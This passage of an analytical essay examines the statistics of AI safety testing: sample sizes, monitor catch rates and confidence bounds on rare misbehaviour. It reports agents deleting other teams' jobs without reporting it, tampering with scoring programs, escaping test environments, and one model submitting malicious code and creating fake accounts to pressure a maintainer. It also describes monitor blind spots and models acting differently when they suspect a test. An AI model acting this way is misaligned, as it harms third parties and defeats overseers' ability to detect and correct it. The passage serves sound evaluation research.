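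A long clean record can make this test slow to react to a change. After a million clean reviewed uses, the ratio is so low that it would take more than 40 defections to raise the alarm, even if they all resulted from a software library released the day before. Quality engineers deal with this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called a *cumulative sum chart*. Two defections within about 17,900 reviewed uses then raise the alarm, whatever happened earlier. However, the developer gives up the permanent 5% limit on false alarms. A model that defects at the tolerable rate would set off a false alarm roughly once in 700,000 reviewed uses.

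### What developers have found

Anthropic (2025) described automatic monitoring of how its staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. The fullest results come from its April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The monitors found the model being dishonest about excessive measures it had taken to finish a task, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs (0.0002%). Ruling out a rate that low before release would have taken about 1.5 million tests with no such behaviour. However, the figure includes only what the monitors caught, and one of them flagged just 72% of a set of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning.

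The monitors also found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But they didn't alert researchers to two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, and the second stage discarded them, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for other risks.

Anthropic's report also directly compares monitoring with testing before release. Its researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only under conditions that were plausible in real use but absent from their audit. The audit missed the model, but the monitoring system detected its harmful behaviour. This is a single planted example, but sampling from deployment should help most with this kind of misbehaviour, which depends on the input.

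Gaps in coverage have caused some of the clearest monitoring failures. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was not covered by monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. By the end of August, the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models.

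Anthropic ran a larger search after learning that its models might have reached real systems during security tests. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automated filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed.

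*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of employees, and it took unwanted actions that no existing test had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reads the whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions or failures, so its account does not show how many problems monitoring missed.

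A limited release with full review is similar to a test on the deployment distribution. If the judge catches 90% of defections and finds none in the first 30,000 uses, the 95% upper bound on the defection rate is about one in 9,000. This bound may not hold for wider use, because employees of an AI company may send different inputs from later users.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Whether a developer can accept 22 defections before the first detection depends on what each one does. If each defection puts a security hole in one customer's code, the developer can search the stored records for the other holes and repair them. If the first defection leaks a key that protects every customer's data, a review the next day comes too late. Anthropic describes its offline monitoring as a significant defence against threats it can recover from. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use models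 safely even if they may be misaligned, design deployments around this distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable harm.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably act more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose the model acts independently with the same probability at each of n opportunities. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when that probability is 1/n, and is then about 37% for large n. The chance that it acts either never or more than once is therefore at least about 63%. But when the probability is 1/n, more than half of that 63% comes from cases in which the model never acts, and if it acts at all, it acts only once about 58% of the time. The overall risk of a single action is limited, but it does not follow that a model that acts once will probably act again.

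To prevent irreversible harm, a judge must review each action before it takes effect. If a judge that catches 90% of defections checks every action by the coding assistant, and the developer withdraws the assistant after the first confirmed catch, there is a 10% chance that the first defection gets through. If the developer instead blocks the defections the judge catches but keeps the assistant in service, about ten defections will get through in a million uses. To keep the chance of any getting through below 5%, the judge would have to catch about 99.95% of defections.

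False alarms also do more harm when they interrupt work. A judge that wrongly flags one use in 1,000 would stop about 1,000 legitimate uses in a million. If only 1% of uses involve an irreversible action, such as publishing code or destroying the only copy of a file, the developer could have the judge check only those and reduce the false alarms to about ten.

Both companies have added monitors that can intervene. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts after the tests had run. In August 2026 it introduced a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the offline monitors missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic built these monitors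 after the incidents, so their success is only limited evidence that they would catch unfamiliar failures.

OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. In replays of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

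## What do published test results on current models support?

Most public safety tests are large enough to rule out a defection rate of one in 100 but far too small to rule out one in 10,000. Results on the newest models often come from a few hundred runs, so small differences between the safest models mean little, and a model that never defected in testing could still defect thousands of times in a million uses.

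### Eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with the number of clean results needed for different rates of misbehaviour. The table covers five of the suites and treats each prompt as one independent test.

| Suite | Prompts | A clean record rules out rates above | Chance of missing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% | 98% |
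| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% | 81% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of one in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. Kaur puts the shortfall for rare harms at three orders of magnitude. That is correct for a rate of one in a million, which would require about 1,400 times as many prompts as the largest suite has. For a rate of one in 10,000, the largest suite would need to be 14 times as large, and AdvBench 58 times as large.

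These figures depend only on the number of prompts, because Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them. They also overstate what some of the suites can detect. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful answers. The suites also use different scoring rules, and a stricter rule counts more borderline answers as harmful, which raises the harm rate and makes it easier to detect.

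The prompts are also unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what deliberate attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

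Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes more tests than ruling out a given failure rate. If the true rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time, and the largest suite would detect it 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Developers' reports rarely include enough data for such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave the correlation between tests.

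### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. For each of 20 models, the published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

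Gray Swan's overview does not identify the judge or give the total number of runs, but 125 is a reasonable working figure. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which would give 125 runs if every scenario had one variant. A single instance of cheating would then give a rate of exactly 0.8%, the lowest published. The actual total is probably higher, because some published rates, such as 1.1% and 4.1%, are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, which is close to 125.

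| Model | Published cheating rate | 95% interval for 125 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.02–4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.3–9.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.9–14.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 42–60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54–71% |

The best and worst models clearly differ, but the ranking among the best is mostly guesswork. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% may amount to less than one run, and telling such rates apart reliably would take about 16,000 runs of each model. If Astra and Fable 5.2 had the same true rate, a gap at least as large as one run in 125 versus five in 125 would still arise by chance about 21% of the time. For Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, that probability is about 1%, which is fairly good evidence of a difference, but weaker if a reader picked that pair from 20 models after seeing the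 results. The results for Fable 5.2 and Neon are too close to show which has the lower rate.

These calculations treat all 125 runs as independent, although they cover only 25 scenarios, so they overstate how well the results generalize to other scenarios. The rates also can't be used directly as estimates of how often agents cheat in deployment, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat. The test is not designed to find rare cheating. An agent that cheats in one run out of 10,000 would have about a 99% chance of not cheating in any of 125 runs.

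Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. It reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Because the successes are so concentrated, these attempts provide far less information than the same number of independent tests would.

### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of them to Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%, on one difficult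 challenge with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. Claude Opus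 5 judged whether the model continued the attack, and counted preparing for an attack as continuing.

The added statements did not reduce Mythos 5's observed attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays, so the true rate is at least 89% at 95% confidence. The statements could still have a small effect, since a model that attacked 90% of the time would have a 7% chance of attacking in all 25. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking had a much larger effect. The model then continued in three of 25 replays, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 31% for the true rate.

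Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked Mythos 5 about the situation. Once the summary contained about four of the statements, the model usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A test made up of direct questions would therefore have made the model look much safer than it was. Several other models showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, though its size depended on the wording of the question.

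These replays all start from the same moment in one incident. They show that Mythos 5's behaviour there was not a fluke, but not how often similar situations arise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting after several failed attempts at a solution, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Opus 5 both ran and judged the simulations. The intervals in the table assume that runs are independent, and the last two rows give one-sided bounds.

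| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56–64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27–38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.01–1.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | up to 0.6% |

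The finding that Mythos 5 attacked most often is secure. Mythos 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be about four standard errors even if each of the 100 scenarios counted as a single test. The four lowest rates are much harder to rank. Opus 5 attacked in about five of 500 runs and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. If both had the same true rate, all five attacks would still fall among Opus 5's runs by chance about 9% of the time.

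Järviniemi and colleagues also conclude that six of the eight models sometimes attempt such an attack. One case is enough to support this claim about a model, provided the judge classified it correctly. Mythos 5.1 had only one case, which is as many as would be expected by mistake from a judge that wrongly flagged one run in 300.

The rates also depend on what the tester counts as misbehaviour. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider. When it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm or scope, so its rate might rise in a scenario where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could process before the test was due to end, and some of those runs may have been clean only because they ended early.

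Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also said much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, although when asked afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as a purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect how often it would attack real targets.

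### What a count of zero still allows

The next table converts five zero or near-zero results into upper bounds. The third row repeats the two AISI zeros under the most cautious assumption, that all runs of the same scenario would have ended the same way. The fourth row is OpenAI's set of replayed coding tasks from before GPT-6 Astra's release. The last column assumes that the uses resemble the tests.

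| Result | Unit of trial | Judge | Count | 95% upper bound | Defections allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5: delivering malicious code | Simulated run | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| GPT-5.5: delivering malicious code | Simulated run | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 500 | 0.60% | 6,000 |
| Either model, counted by scenario | Scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
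| GPT-6 Astra: acting on a broader misaligned plan | Replayed coding task | Automated monitor | 0 of 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| Claude models: breaking into outside systems | Transcript reviewed | Claude | 4 of 9.2 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bounds in the first three rows are loose because there are few tests, but these tests are also much harsher than ordinary use. Few users give a model a cybersecurity challenge that it has already failed several times. Opus 5.5's rate across all its uses could therefore be far below 1%, though the 300 runs do not establish this. Its awareness of testing means the rate could also be higher. If it behaved well in 90% of the runs because it recognised them as tests, only about 30 runs would be informative, and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

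OpenAI's bound is about 100 times lower than the one for GPT-5.5, mostly because OpenAI ran about 100 times as many tests. Its tasks also came from real work, although only from its own staff. The two results concern different behaviour, so they don't show that Astra is 100 times safer than GPT-5.5. In AISI's scenarios, Astra delivered malicious code in almost a third of runs.

A count of zero also depends on what the judge can detect. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and checked it against cases that people had identified. It still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. Confirmed cases are a narrower category than detected ones. The abstract of *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding assistants, reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four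 frontier models. It does not give the number of trials, so readers cannot use it to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

The last row of the table has the lowest bound and the least certain denominator. It comes from Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four incidents among the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed give an upper bound of about one in a million. Using all 481 million transcripts in the search lowers the bound to one in 53 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without access cannot break into an outside system. The three incidents in the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, give a bound of one in 18,000, or 55 in a million. The choice of denominator changes the bound by a factor of almost 3,000.

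The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew of, but four successes out of four show only that it catches at least 47% of such cases. If it caught just 47%, all its bounds would roughly double. The four incidents were also not independent, because they all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and, through a configuration error, connected to the internet. The count therefore partly measures how often that error gave Claude an opportunity to break in. The rate of break-ins among transcripts with such an opportunity could be far higher than one in a million.
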